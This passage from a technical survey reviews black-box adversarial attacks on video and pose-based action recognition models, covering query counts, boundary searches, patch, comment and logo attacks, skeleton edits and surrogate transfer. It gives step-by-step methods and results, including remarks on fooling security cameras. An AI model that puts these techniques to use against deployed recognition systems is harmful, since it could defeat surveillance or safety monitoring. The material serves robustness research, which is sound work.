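The differences in average query counts between models come more from failed attacks than from the number of queries successful attacks need. On UCF-101, untargeted attacks on C3D failed for 13.8 per cent of clips. If each failure used all 60,000 queries, the successful attacks averaged about 3,700. The same calculation gives about 4,400 for TPN and 3,400 for I3D. TPN therefore seems to have more clips on which the attack fails altogether, while its other clips need about as many queries as those on C3D or I3D.

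Li and colleagues also ran the Motion-Excited Sampler under the same conditions. In untargeted attacks, GEO-TRAP used between 47 and 73 per cent fewer queries than the sampler on Jester and between 13 and 67 per cent fewer on UCF-101. Jester's hand gestures look alike in single frames, so a model needs the movement to tell them apart. The results fit the researchers' suggestion that noise structured over time disrupts how the model processes motion, though they could also reflect other differences between the datasets.

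A smaller search space doesn't always reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Zhang and colleagues tried repeating one noise frame throughout the clip, which cuts the number of values to search to 1/32 for a 32-frame clip. Against I3D on Kinetics-400, this took fewer queries than independent noise in every frame, but on the UCF-101 subset it took more (22,908 queries versus 15,798). As with V-BAD's patches, the smaller space helps only if it retains enough of the true gradient.

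### Choosing frames and regions

Another way to shrink the search is to leave most of the clip unaltered. In *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) start with a second clip that the model labels differently and use the difference between the two clips as the first perturbation. They remove this difference from one frame at a time and query the model. If the label stays wrong and its probability remains high, the attack can probably do without altering that frame. The attacker drops the most dispensable frames from the perturbation first, as long as the average change to the video stays below a set limit. A saliency detector, which picks out visually prominent areas, then restricts the perturbation to part of each frame. Finally, the attack refines the perturbation using only the model's labels.

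Wei and colleagues report that the selection cut the number of queries for untargeted attacks by more than 28 per cent. Their figures show this for three of the four combinations of model and dataset. For C3D, the median fell from 17,998 to 12,940 on UCF-101 (28.1 per cent), but from 14,510 to 10,616 on HMDB-51 (26.8 per cent). The reduction came mainly from choosing regions. Choosing frames alone lowered the median by only 9 per cent for C3D on UCF-101, and raised it by 19 per cent for the recurrent model on the same dataset, because ranking the frames itself takes queries. This overhead was worse in targeted attacks, where the search for frames used about 40 per cent of the queries.

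The attack ranks the frames before refining the perturbation and doesn't revise the ranking afterwards. In *Sparse Black-box Video Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Wei and Li (2020) instead use the results of the attack to guide the selection. A clip of 16 frames has 65,536 selections, far too many to try. They therefore train a small recurrent network, the agent, to give each frame a probability of selection. They draw a set of frames from these probabilities, attack those frames using NES, and adjust the network according to a reward. The reward is higher if the chosen frames differ from one another, represent the clip well and allow a successful attack with small changes.

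For C3D on UCF-101, the attack took an average of 9,402 queries and succeeded on 86 per cent of clips, compared with 13,610 queries and 79 per cent for the heuristic attack. On HMDB-51 it succeeded on 98 per cent of clips, compared with 78 per cent for the heuristic attack, but took 24,949 queries instead of 11,871. The reward partly explains the high count, because an attack that uses between 15,000 and 30,000 queries loses only a thousandth of the attack reward. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by saving queries until it nears the limit. The reward depends much more on the size of the perturbation. In a test on 20 videos, selecting frames with the agent cut the average change per pixel value from 6.5 to 1.9 on the scale from 0 to 255.

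*Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) extended this approach with cooperating agents that choose frames and regions together. Its attack, AstFocus, still estimates gradients, but only within the selected parts of the video.

The 2025 method by Ramesh Babu and colleagues uses two agents instead of estimating gradients. One agent selects frames, and the other chooses a large patch in each selected frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds a distortion of fixed strength to the smaller patch: random noise, blur, or dead pixels that imitate a faulty sensor. It repeats this until the label changes, then removes any unnecessary distortion. Against SlowFast on UCF-101, the attack averaged 419 queries with dead pixels, with a 94 per cent success rate, and 852 queries with random noise, with an 86 per cent success rate. Against C3D,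 random noise took 2,829 queries and succeeded on 96 per cent of clips.

These query counts are low, but they are averages for the test videos and exclude the queries used to train the agents. Ramesh Babu and colleagues first train the agents using the target model's scores on other videos, setting aside 70 per cent of each dataset for this purpose. An attacker who had to train the agents against a remote system would need many more queries in total. A small average change also does little to guarantee that viewers won't notice anything, because dead pixels concentrated in one patch can stand out even if the rest of the frame is untouched.

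The same paper's comparison with older attacks appears to contain errors. Several averages exceed its stated limit of 10,000 queries. It also gives the attack by Yan and colleagues a success rate of 63 per cent against C3D on UCF-101, whereas they reported 86 per cent. The lower figure matches the share of frames they left unaltered, so it may have come from the wrong column. For GEO-TRAP against SlowFast, it lists 4,334 queries and 84 per cent success, whereas Li and colleagues reported 1,547 queries and 98.8 per cent. Different limits and trained models could account for some of that gap.

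### Comparing the query counts

All the figures below are for untargeted attacks on UCF-101, with budgets given as a share of the brightness range.

| Method | Feedback | Target model | Budget | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAD, 2019 | Top label and its probability | I3D | 0.05 | 3,642 (mean, successes only) | 100% |
| V-BAD, run by Zhang and colleagues | Top label and its probability | I3D | 0.03 | 8,819 (mean, all clips) | 97% |
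| Motion-Excited Sampler, 2020 | Scores of at least two labels | I3D | 0.03 | 4,748 (mean, all clips) | 98% |
| Motion-Excited Sampler, run by Li and colleagues | Scores | I3D | 0.039 | 7,400 (mean, all clips) | 94% |
| GEO-TRAP, 2021 | Scores | I3D | 0.039 | 4,887 (mean, all clips) | 97% |
| Heuristic attack, 2019 | Top label and its probability | C3D | No limit per value | 12,940 (median) | 100% |
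| Frame selection by reinforcement learning, 2020 | Top label and its probability | C3D | 0.05 | 9,402 (mean) | 86% |
| Two agents with random noise, 2025 | Scores | C3D | Noise of fixed strength | 2,829 (mean, without training) | 96% |

Only two pairs of rows can be compared directly: the second and third, from experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and the fourth and fifth, from those by Li and colleagues. Even in the first pair, the Motion-Excited Sampler has the advantage of seeing more scores. Its two rows show how much a result can vary between laboratories. Li and colleagues allowed larger changes than Zhang and colleagues had, which should have made the attack easier, yet they measured 56 per cent more queries. The last three rows differ in budget and in how they count queries, so they can't show how much the number of queries needed to attack C3D fell between 2019 and 2025.

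Every target in the table is a convolutional model, so these counts don't indicate how many queries an attack on a video transformer would need. They also apply only if the attacker can submit the same stored clip repeatedly, which a live camera would not allow.

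## What if the system reveals only its decision, or only a small area can be changed?

When a system returns only its final label, most small changes to the input leave that label the same, so an attacker can't use them to estimate a gradient. Small changes are informative only at the decision boundary, where two labels meet and a tiny change can flip the output from one to the other. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first and then move along it.

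### Searching along the boundary

Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published for images in 2018, starts from an input that the model already labels wrongly. In a targeted attack, this can be any example of the target class. In an untargeted attack, the attacker mixes more and more random noise into the original until the label changes. The attacker then takes a small random step sideways, followed by a small step towards the original, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the step, and otherwise discards it and tries another.

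The perturbation therefore starts out huge. The attacker keeps only versions that the model misclassifies and uses further queries to make the perturbation smaller. A 100 per cent success rate means little for such an attack unless the size of the perturbation is limited.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, point out that Boundary Attack wastes the queries it spends on discarded steps. A step that restores the correct label also shows which way the boundary lies. Their attack uses both kinds of answer to estimate a direction:

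ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu) u.

Here x is a point on the boundary, the sum runs over B random directions u of length 1, and δ is the size of the small test change. The answer φ is +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the correct one. Averaging the directions with these signs gives a direction that points roughly straight across the boundary, into the wrong-label region.

To illustrate the method, suppose a clip has only two pixel values, so each version of it is a point on a plane. The original clip is at (0, 0), and the model mislabels any point whose coordinates add up to more than 4. The attacker doesn't know this rule and starts at (6, 0), which the model mislabels.

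1. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between (6, 0) and the original, and finds the boundary at (4, 0). The perturbation now has length 4.
2. The attacker tests four small steps from there. Right and up give a wrong label, while left and down give the correct one. The average of the signed directions is (0.5, 0.5), which points diagonally up and to the right, directly away from the boundary.
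3. The attacker takes a long step in that direction, to about (6.8, 2.8). Had the label become correct again, they would have halved the step until it was wrong.
4. The attacker searches along the line back to the original and meets the boundary at about (2.8, 1.2). The perturbation now has length 3.06.

A second round shortens the perturbation to 2.91. The shortest possible one, which ends at (2, 2), has length 2.83.

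On real images, the attack uses 100 random directions in the first round and gradually more in later rounds. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested it on a standard convolutional network, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value, as a share of the brightness range.

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 26.2% | 23.4% | 3.0% |
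| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 5.7% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 61.5% | 59.6% | 32.6% |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 32.9% | 21.9% | 9.1% |

The score-based video attacks described earlier mostly allowed changes of 3 to 5 per cent. HopSkipJump's untargeted attacks got below that range within 5,000 queries, but its targeted attacks were still well above it after 20,000.

These results are for single images, and a 32-frame clip has 32 times as many values. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suspect that larger inputs need more queries, so video would probably take more. The closest evidence for video is the heuristic attack described earlier, which typically took more than 10,000 queries against C3D, though only its final stage relied on labels alone.

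HopSkipJump also shares a practical weakness with V-BAD. Its test changes are so small that saving the image in an ordinary file format would round them away. In a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, they are typically less than 1/150,000 of the brightness range per value, and they shrink further as the input grows.

### Patches with label-only feedback

Instead of making tiny changes, an attacker can replace a small part of the picture. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced STDE, an attack that does this using only the labels the model returns. It pastes rectangles from a second video, which the model labels differently, into the clip under attack.

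The attacker searches for the upper-left and lower-right corners of the rectangle in each frame. They also search for which frames need a rectangle at all, and record this as a list of yes-or-no values. A 16-frame clip then needs 64 coordinates and 16 yes-or-no values. The attacker doesn't have to search for colours, because the second video supplies them.

STDE gets around the lack of scores by using a number that the attacker can compute without the model, namely the total area of the rectangles. A candidate that fails to fool the model counts as infinitely bad. Among those that succeed, smaller is better, with a bonus if the rectangles overlap from frame to frame. The search keeps 15 successful candidates and repeats the following steps:

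1. The attacker takes the best candidate and shifts its corners by the difference between two others, picked at random. If the others place a corner at 50 and 44, for example, the new corner moves by 6 pixels.
2. A frame keeps its rectangle only if the best candidate and at least one of the other two have one there. This step can only reduce the number of altered frames.
3. The attacker moves the corners by up to one more pixel and switches one or two frames on or off at random, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
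4. The attacker queries the model once. If the new candidate is better than the worst of the 15, it takes that one's place.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues attacked C3D, TPN and a non-local network (a convolutional model with extra layers that link distant points in the clip). STDE succeeded on every clip. The table shows the average share of the whole video the rectangles covered and the average number of queries.

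| Target model and dataset | Untargeted: area | Untargeted: queries | Targeted: area | Targeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.1% | 2,600 | 18.7% | 2,700 |
| Non-local, UCF-101 | 0.7% | 2,620 | 9.3% | 2,820 |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.6% | 2,730 | 9.4% | 2,850 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.1% | 1,800 | 26.1% | 8,310 |
| Non-local, Kinetics-400 | 1.0% | 2,783 | 7.0% | 3,751 |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.1% | 2,798 | 20.0% | 3,677 |

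The perfect success rate is largely a result of the design, since the search starts with clips that already fool the model and sets no upper limit on the area changed. The size of that area is therefore more informative. It is small in untargeted attacks, and choosing which frames to change helps to reduce it. Choosing frames made a larger difference in targeted attacks. Against the non-local network on Kinetics-400, it reduced the share of the video covered by the rectangles from 18.4 per cent to 7.0 per cent.

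The targeted results are less convincing as evidence of a flaw in the models. In one example, the attack turns "Surfing" into "Billiards" by pasting in footage of billiards. If such footage fills a quarter of the clip, "Billiards" is no longer an obviously wrong answer. Targeted attacks couldn't find a starting point when the rectangles contained plain blocks or random noise instead of footage. Replacing clips from the test dataset with ten YouTube videos hardly changed the areas or query counts, so an attacker wouldn't need the model's training data.

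### Comments and logos in plain sight

A patch attack limits how many pixel values change but not how much each one changes, the reverse of the perturbation budget used so far. White text over a dark pixel with a value of 40 raises it to 255, a change of 215 steps, while a budget of 0.05 allows fewer than 13. By that standard a caption is a very large perturbation, although viewers see captions every day and rarely find them suspicious. For patches, researchers instead report the share of the picture they cover, sometimes counting visually prominent areas separately, and ask people whether the result looks natural.

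*Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses the viewer comments that scroll across the picture on some video sites. An image-captioning model writes a sentence about the first frame, and the attack adds four copies of it to the video in white. A small recurrent network, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the position and transparency of each comment. It receives a penalty when comments overlap and a reward when the probability of the correct label falls, so the attack needs the model's probability scores.

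On UCF-101, the comments covered 5.5 to 7.5 per cent of the video. They fooled C3D on 90.1 per cent of clips, a recurrent model on 99.5 per cent and the slow branch of SlowFast on 96.5 per cent. Random placement with the same number of tries fooled these models on 68.8, 97.4 and 89.6 per cent. The search therefore added little against the recurrent model and SlowFast, since an attacker with enough tries could usually fool them by placing the text at random. Those two models were also fairly inaccurate on unaltered clips, at 64.9 and 63.4 per cent.

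The attack is weaker without scores. When Jiang, Chen and colleagues ran it against C3D on UCF-101, it succeeded on 70.9 per cent of clips with scores and 59.4 per cent with labels only. Their version, which places white comments using the STDE search, reached 65.3 per cent with about a quarter of the queries. This version could make the model give a chosen wrong label for only 17.8 per cent of clips, or 23.8 per cent if the letters showed pieces of a target video instead of plain white.

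*Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes only a logo placed on the video. The attacker first builds small images that the model assigns to the target class, then uses style transfer to give an ordinary logo their colours and textures. A trained agent chooses the logo, style, size and position, and gets a higher reward for small logos near a corner. If the label still hasn't changed, the attacker alters small squares of pixels inside the logo and keeps the changes that improve the score.

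The first two stages were usually enough for untargeted attacks on C3D and I3D, which succeeded 80 to 96 per cent of the time across four datasets. For targeted attacks, the same stages succeeded only 5 to 14 per cent of the time. Altering the pixels inside the logo raised the targeted success rate to between 33 and 76 per cent, so the ordinary-looking logo is mainly a place to hide a more conventional perturbation.

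Making an attack look natural takes more queries. Against C3D on UCF-101, the untargeted logo attack took an average of 3,314 queries and succeeded on 96 per cent of clips. In the same test, a patch optimised by random search, with no attempt to look natural, took 214 queries and succeeded on 98 per cent. On Kinetics-400, however, the patch succeeded on 64 per cent of clips, compared with 97 per cent for the logo.

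Tang and colleagues also recruited 100 people online and divided them between two tests. One group rated how natural each video looked without knowing which ones had been altered, and gave similar ratings to altered and clean videos. The other group knew which video carried the logo, and rated more than half of the altered videos "very unaffected" in meaning. In a further test, viewers found logos harder to notice in a corner (average rating 4.2) than in the centre (2.7), on a scale where 5 means very hard.

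These ratings apply to clips that people upload and share, where a logo is normal. Security camera footage may include a time stamp, but it would not normally include a company logo or a viewer's comment, and an operator who knows the camera would probably question either.

### Systems that recognise actions from body poses

Some action recognisers work from the positions of a person's joints, or keypoints, which a separate pose estimator finds in each frame. An attacker who alters the pixels must therefore shift the estimated keypoints enough to mislead the action classifier.

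*A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, which Mroczek and Kepski published in September 2026, does this with a version of the boundary search. The attack compares the pose in the original frame with the pose in the altered frame using object keypoint similarity, or OKS. Each keypoint that has moved a distance d contributes

exp(−d² / 2s²κ²),

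where s is the size of the person and κ is a tolerance for that type of keypoint. The OKS is the average over the visible keypoints. It is 1 for identical poses and approaches 0 as they move apart. A keypoint that has moved by exactly sκ contributes 0.61.

The attacker starts by adding strong noise to a frame. In each of 15 rounds, they try 30 random changes that leave the amount of noise the same, and keep the one that lowers the OKS most. The finished perturbation becomes the starting point for the next frame. The limit is 902 queries per frame, or 28,864 for a 32-frame clip.

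Mroczek and Kepski call the attack decision-based because it uses no confidence scores. But it needs the keypoint coordinates, which move gradually as the picture changes and so guide the attacker much as a score would. The attack would not work on a service that returned only "running" or "falling". The attack never queries the action classifier, so any wrong action label is a by-product of the damaged pose.

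The researchers tested four pose estimators, each feeding the same action classifier, on sports videos from the Penn Action dataset. They also tested random noise with the same number of queries and the same limit on pixel changes. The table gives the accuracy of the action labels, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Pose estimator | Original videos | OKS attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
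| ResNet-50 | 79.03% | 72.85% (6.18) | 78.06% (0.97) |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.52% | 66.30% (7.22) | 72.38% (1.14) |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.80% | 69.87% (6.93) | 72.53% (4.27) |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.73% | 57.87% (13.86) | 65.33% (6.40) |

For YOLO-Pose M, noise alone caused more than 60 per cent of the drop, and the search added only 2.66 points. The test used 35 per cent of the dataset's test videos, and the entire dataset has 2,326 videos, so 2.66 points is fewer than 22 videos. For YOLO-Pose S, which had the largest drop, noise accounted for nearly half. The evidence that the search itself caused the drop is strongest for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where noise did little.

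Those two rely on a separate detector to find the person before they locate the keypoints, and under attack the detector lost the person more often. With ResNet-50, the average number of lost detections per video rose from 4.9 to 16.3. When the researchers instead supplied the person's position from the unaltered frames, the fall in OKS shrank from 0.132 to 0.054. More than half of the harm therefore came from failing to find the person properly, and an attack on the detector alone might do nearly as well.

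These drops are also small compared with the success rates of attacks on pixel-based classifiers. The two aren't directly comparable, because the OKS attack doesn't target the action label and the action classifier was never trained on Penn Action, which may make it easier to disrupt. The perturbation isn't especially faint either, since the reported distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps out of 255, close to the attack's maximum of 10.

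### Altering the joint coordinates directly

Earlier attacks on pose-based systems edit the joint coordinates directly, not the camera picture. *BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) needs only the classifier's final label. It starts from a recorded motion that the classifier labels differently from the original and moves it towards the original. A skeleton has fewer than 100 adjustable values per frame, so the search is much smaller than in a picture. But people are good at noticing unnatural movement, and a small jerk in one joint can reveal the attack.

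BASAR therefore adds a correction after each pair of boundary steps. The correction restores bone lengths, keeps the joints within the angles a body can reach, and matches the acceleration of the original motion. The attack succeeded on every motion tested, across three classifiers and three datasets. Plain Boundary Attack also succeeded every time, but it distorted the bones so badly that the skeleton was no longer recognisable. With one classifier and dataset, bone lengths changed by an average of 912 per cent.

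The correction works better against some classifiers than others. On a high-quality motion-capture dataset, 99.55 per cent of the motions altered to attack one classifier met all the bone and joint limits in every frame, compared with only 0.13 per cent for another. In side-by-side tests on that dataset, viewers saw no difference in about 90 per cent of cases. Diao and colleagues left the other two datasets out of the viewing tests because the recordings were already too noisy for people to tell whether a motion had been attacked. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022) extends the results to another dataset, again with a 100 per cent success rate.

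*TASAR* (2024) needs no queries to the target because it computes the altered motion on a surrogate model. Its average success rate against other models was 35.5 per cent, 8.1 percentage points above the best general-purpose transfer method in the comparison. BASAR reached 100 per cent, but it can keep querying the target until it finds a motion that works.

Both attacks assume that the attacker can change the data after pose estimation. This is plausible for a service that accepts motion-capture files, but in a camera system the coordinates normally pass between programs inside the same installation. An intruder who could change them there could also replace a fall with a recording of someone walking, and would need a subtle perturbation only if somebody checked the skeletons against the video. The OKS attack does not require this access, but the attacker must be able to alter the frames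 and read the resulting keypoints.

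## How can an attack work without querying the target model?

An attacker who gets no outputs from the target model cannot estimate its gradient, but can still compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and try it on the target. How often this works depends largely on how similar the two models are.

### Why a perturbation can transfer, and why it often fails to

Models trained separately can learn similar features. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*. They ran 400 Kinetics-400 clips through image and video classifiers and found some similarity between the features in their inner layers, though they had picked the image-model layers that matched best, which favours their case. In a more convincing test, they attacked a video model and showed the altered frames to ResNet-101, an image classifier not used in the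 attack, and its features changed too. This fits the fragile-features account described earlier. If a faint pattern in the data predicts the label, several models may learn it, and reversing it can mislead them all.

But two models with similar features can still have quite different gradients. *From Pretrain to Pain* derives the difference for a target built by retraining the surrogate. By the chain rule, the surrogate's gradient contains the product of the slopes of its layers, J₁J₂…Jₘ. If retraining changes each slope Jᵢ to Jᵢ + Hᵢ, the two gradients differ in proportion to

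(J₁ + H₁)(J₂ + H₂)…(Jₘ + Hₘ) − J₁J₂…Jₘ.

For two layers this equals J₁H₂ + H₁J₂ + H₁H₂. A change in either layer is enough to alter the gradient, and changes in many layers compound. The formula doesn't give the size of the difference, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular attack will transfer.

The surrogate's gradient may need to match the target's only roughly. Suppose every value in the target's gradient has the same size, and the attacker moves each pixel value by ε using the signs of the surrogate's gradient. If a share p of the signs is right, the attack has 2p − 1 times the effect it would have with all of them right. With 52 per cent right, it has 4 per cent of the full effect. This 4 per cent is about the alignment estimated earlier for a typical untargeted V-BAD attack, which nearly always succeeds.

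An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient for many steps may exploit quirks that only the surrogate has. Researchers call this overfitting to the surrogate and have several ways to reduce it. The attacker can add momentum, which combines each new gradient with the earlier ones, or resize the frames at random between steps. For video, they can average the gradient over copies of the clip shifted in time. They can also attack several surrogates at once, in the hope that whatever fools all of them will also fool the target.

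### A surrogate trained for the same task

The attack is easiest when the surrogate was trained on the same dataset, with the same labels, as the target. In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (2022), Xie, Wang and colleagues tested five models fine-tuned on UCF-101, including C3D, I3D and a recurrent network. They computed a perturbation on one model, kept the altered videos that fooled it, and tried those on the other four. Between 81 and 97 per cent also fooled the new model.

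These rates exclude every video on which the attack failed against the surrogate, so they overstate how often an attacker would succeed. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data and labels could instead train a surrogate to imitate the target's outputs, but Gupta and colleagues point out that this takes many queries. The attacker only has to make those queries once, and can then use the surrogate on any number of clips.

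### An image model instead of a video model

V-BAD uses image models only to choose its starting directions, then relies on queries. The attack by Wei and colleagues, called I2V (image to video), uses image models for the whole perturbation. It alters one frame at a time:

1. The attacker adds a tiny constant, 0.01/255, to every value in the frame. Without it the altered and original features would be identical, and the gradient used in step 3 would be zero.
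2. The attacker runs both versions of the frame through a public image classifier as far as a middle layer, and computes the cosine similarity of the two sets of features.
3. The attacker adjusts the perturbation over 60 steps to make the similarity as low as possible.
4. The attacker trims any change larger than ε, moves on to the next frame, and finally joins the frames into a clip.

The attack doesn't need a label. A classifier usually scores a label with a weighted sum of features, much as the simple model described earlier does with pixel values. If the features are (3, 4) and the weights for the correct label are (0.6, 0.8), the score is 5. Turning the features to (4, −3) keeps their length but makes them perpendicular to the original, and the score falls to 0. This argument is exact only for the last layer of features, but the attack works better on middle layers, where the link to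 the final score is less direct.

Wei and colleagues attacked six video models with ε = 16/255. They used one clip per class, and only clips that all six models had labelled correctly. The table gives the average success rate over the six models.

| Image model used | UCF-101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.7% | 58.2% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 54.3% |
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 55.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 75.0% |
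| All four together | 65.68% | 77.88% |

Most of the combined attack's success seems to come from ResNet-101, since adding the other three models raised the average by only about three or four percentage points. All six video models were built on three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, so the best surrogate was also the one most similar to the targets. The researchers had trained the video models from scratch on Kinetics-400, so copied weights can't explain the similarity. The shared architecture may explain it, and testing video models of another design would show how much the architecture matters. The results for VGG-16 suggest that attacks made with an unrelated image model still transfer, but less often.

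The researchers also compared I2V with ten existing attacks that used video models trained on the same data as the targets. Attacking with the four image models together worked better than the attacks computed on a non-local network or SlowFast, but on Kinetics-400 it worked worse than those computed on TPN. Wei and colleagues suggest that TPN captures motion better, and that disrupting motion matters more on Kinetics-400. If so, an image model is a good substitute mainly when the target can recognise the action from its appearance.

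### A different dataset and a few queries

Gupta and colleagues kept the video surrogate but trained it on UCF-101, then used perturbations computed on it against public models trained on Kinetics-400. The attacker therefore didn't need the target's training data or its full list of labels. The datasets still overlap considerably, since 70 of the 101 UCF-101 classes have a match in Kinetics-400.

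The attack alters the clip with a single gradient step that pushes the surrogate's features in a random direction perpendicular to the original features. The attacker queries the target model only to test the altered clip, and looks only at the label. If the label is still correct, they start again from the original clip, using a new direction perpendicular to all those already tried.

With ε = 4/255, the attack lowered the target's accuracy by 17 per cent of its original value after one query, 29 per cent after 10, 33 per cent after 100 and 35 per cent after 1,000. Most of the benefit of querying came within the first ten queries. Random noise lowered accuracy by only 5 per cent, even with 1,000 tries. The paper also reports higher "attack success rates", such as 50.1 per cent for one query, but these include clips that the model had already got wrong. Judging by the paper's figures, the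 model got about 40 per cent of clips wrong before any attack.

An ordinary one-step attack lowered accuracy by 15.7 per cent, while its many-step version lowered it by only 10.5 per cent, or 13.1 per cent with momentum. This is consistent with the many-step attack overfitting to the surrogate.

The attack was much less effective when the target or its task differed more from the surrogate. With 100 queries, it lowered accuracy by 27 to 35 per cent for four convolutional models, but only 13.5 and 9.4 per cent for two video transformers. The surrogate was convolutional, so the smaller drop could be due to the difference in design as much as to any greater resistance in transformers. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of actions such as putting one object onto another, one query lowered accuracy by 3 per cent and ten by 9 per cent. Few of these actions resemble those in UCF-101, so the surrogate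 has probably learned fewer of the relevant features.

### One perturbation for many videos

I2V and the attack by Gupta and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each clip. U3D, the attack by Xie and colleagues, prepares a single perturbation in advance and adds it to any video. It uses procedural noise, patterns that graphics software generates to imitate textures such as clouds or marble. One version, Perlin noise, has only five adjustable settings, which control how quickly the pattern varies across the picture and over time. Another version, Gabor noise, has three settings.

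To choose the noise settings, the attacker adds the noise to 500 public videos and measures how far it shifts the features in every layer of a surrogate model. Particle swarm optimisation, a search method, tries many settings and gradually moves towards those that shift the features most. The search averages the shift over different starting times, so the finished pattern doesn't have to line up with the start of a clip.

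Xie and colleagues used C3D as the surrogate and took the 500 videos from HMDB-51, with ε = 8/255. They counted any change in the prediction as a success.

| Noise added | C3D, UCF-101 | I3D, UCF-101 | C3D, UCF-Crime | I3D, UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise in every pixel | 5.3% | 1.7% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| Procedural noise, random settings | 43.2% | 40.3% | 52.6% | 51.8% |
| Perlin noise, tuned settings | 82.6% | 80.4% | 92.1% | 87.1% |
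| Gabor noise, tuned settings | 85.4% | 82.9% | 93.4% | 90.2% |

About half of the success came without any surrogate. Procedural noise with random settings changed the prediction for 40 to 53 per cent of videos, compared with less than 10 per cent for independent noise within the same limit. Neighbouring pixels change together in procedural noise, so their effects on a convolutional filter can add up instead of cancelling. The score-based attacks described earlier saved queries similarly, by grouping pixels into patches or moving regions.

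Tuning on the surrogate roughly doubled the success rate, and the improvement was almost as large on I3D as on C3D itself. The perturbation may transfer so well because an attacker with so few settings can hardly tailor it to one model. Adding even 4,000 queries to the target helped only slightly. Gupta and colleagues got different results, but their queries searched for a perturbation for one clip, while U3D's adjusted a few settings shared by all the videos.

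### Using only the public backbone

Developers often build a video system by adding a smaller model, trained for their own task, to a public self-supervised backbone. *From Pretrain to Pain* (AAAI 2026) presents an attack that exploits this, called TVA (Transferable Video Attack). The attacker downloads the same backbone and uses it as the surrogate. They don't need to know the target's task, labels or training data, and they make no queries.

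If the developer has left the backbone frozen (unchanged), the target and the surrogate compute the same features from the same frames, and the only uncertainty is how the added model will respond. If the developer has also retrained the backbone, the features differ, and the difference in gradients derived above applies.

TVA increases the sum of three measures computed from z, the features of the original frames, and z′, the features of the altered frames. The first is the total absolute difference between z and z′. Increasing it moves the features away from their original values but doesn't favour any direction.

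The second is a contrastive loss, which compares each frame's features with those of the other frames in the same batch. For frame i it is

−log [exp(zᵢ·z′ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·z′ⱼ/τ)],

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the most similar frames count. Suppose there are three frames and τ = 0.1. If a frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its own altered version and 0.5 to each of the other two, the loss is about 0.04. If the attack lowers the first similarity to 0.4, the loss rises to about 1.9. Increasing this measure therefore makes an altered frame look less like its own original than like other frames. The paper describes the term as "aligning" clean and altered features, but maximising it drives them apart.

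TVA averages this loss with a second version that swaps the roles of the original and altered frames. The paper argues that the two versions have different gradients and that averaging them gives a more balanced attack. Its derivation leaves out the effect of each altered frame on the losses of the other frames, so the gradients probably differ less than the paper suggests. In experiments, the combined loss still did more damage than the one-way version on four detectors.

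The third measure is the average of 1 − cos(z′ₜ, z′ₜ₊₁) over neighbouring altered frames. Increasing it makes the features differ more from one frame to the next, on the theory that video models rely on smooth changes.

The main test was temporal action detection, which means finding when actions happen in a long video and naming them. The score is mean average precision, which is higher when a detector gives the right label to roughly the right stretch of time. The attack used VideoMAE-Base as the surrogate, an ε of 8/255, and only four gradient steps. The table shows the results on THUMOS14, a dataset of long, unedited videos. The middle column of results is for an attack that uses only the first measure, with momentum.

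| Target detector | Backbone | No attack | First measure only | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActionFormer | Frozen | 50.40% | 6.73% | 0.12% |
| TriDet | Frozen | 49.85% | 6.77% | 0.44% |
| DyFaDet | Frozen | 49.85% | 7.02% | 0.29% |
| AdaTAD | Fine-tuned | 53.17% | 19.18% | 4.07% |
| Average | | 50.07% | 9.93% | 1.23% |

The fall from about 50 to about 1 per cent comes mostly from the three detectors with a frozen backbone. In those tests, the attacker has the part of the target that turns pixels into features and can compute exact gradients through it. Under this report's definition, that is closer to a white-box attack than a black-box one. AdaTAD is the better test of transfer, and its precision fell from 53 per cent to between 3 and 11 per cent, depending on which existing attack the researchers combined with TVA.

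The contrastive term accounts for nearly all of TVA's advantage. Adding it to the first measure cut the average precision from 9.93 to 1.42 per cent, and also adding the term for neighbouring frames lowered it only to 1.23. In repeated runs on a subset of the data, TVA's average varied by about 0.3 points, so the second drop could be due to chance. Disrupting the flow of time seems to matter much less than the paper suggests.

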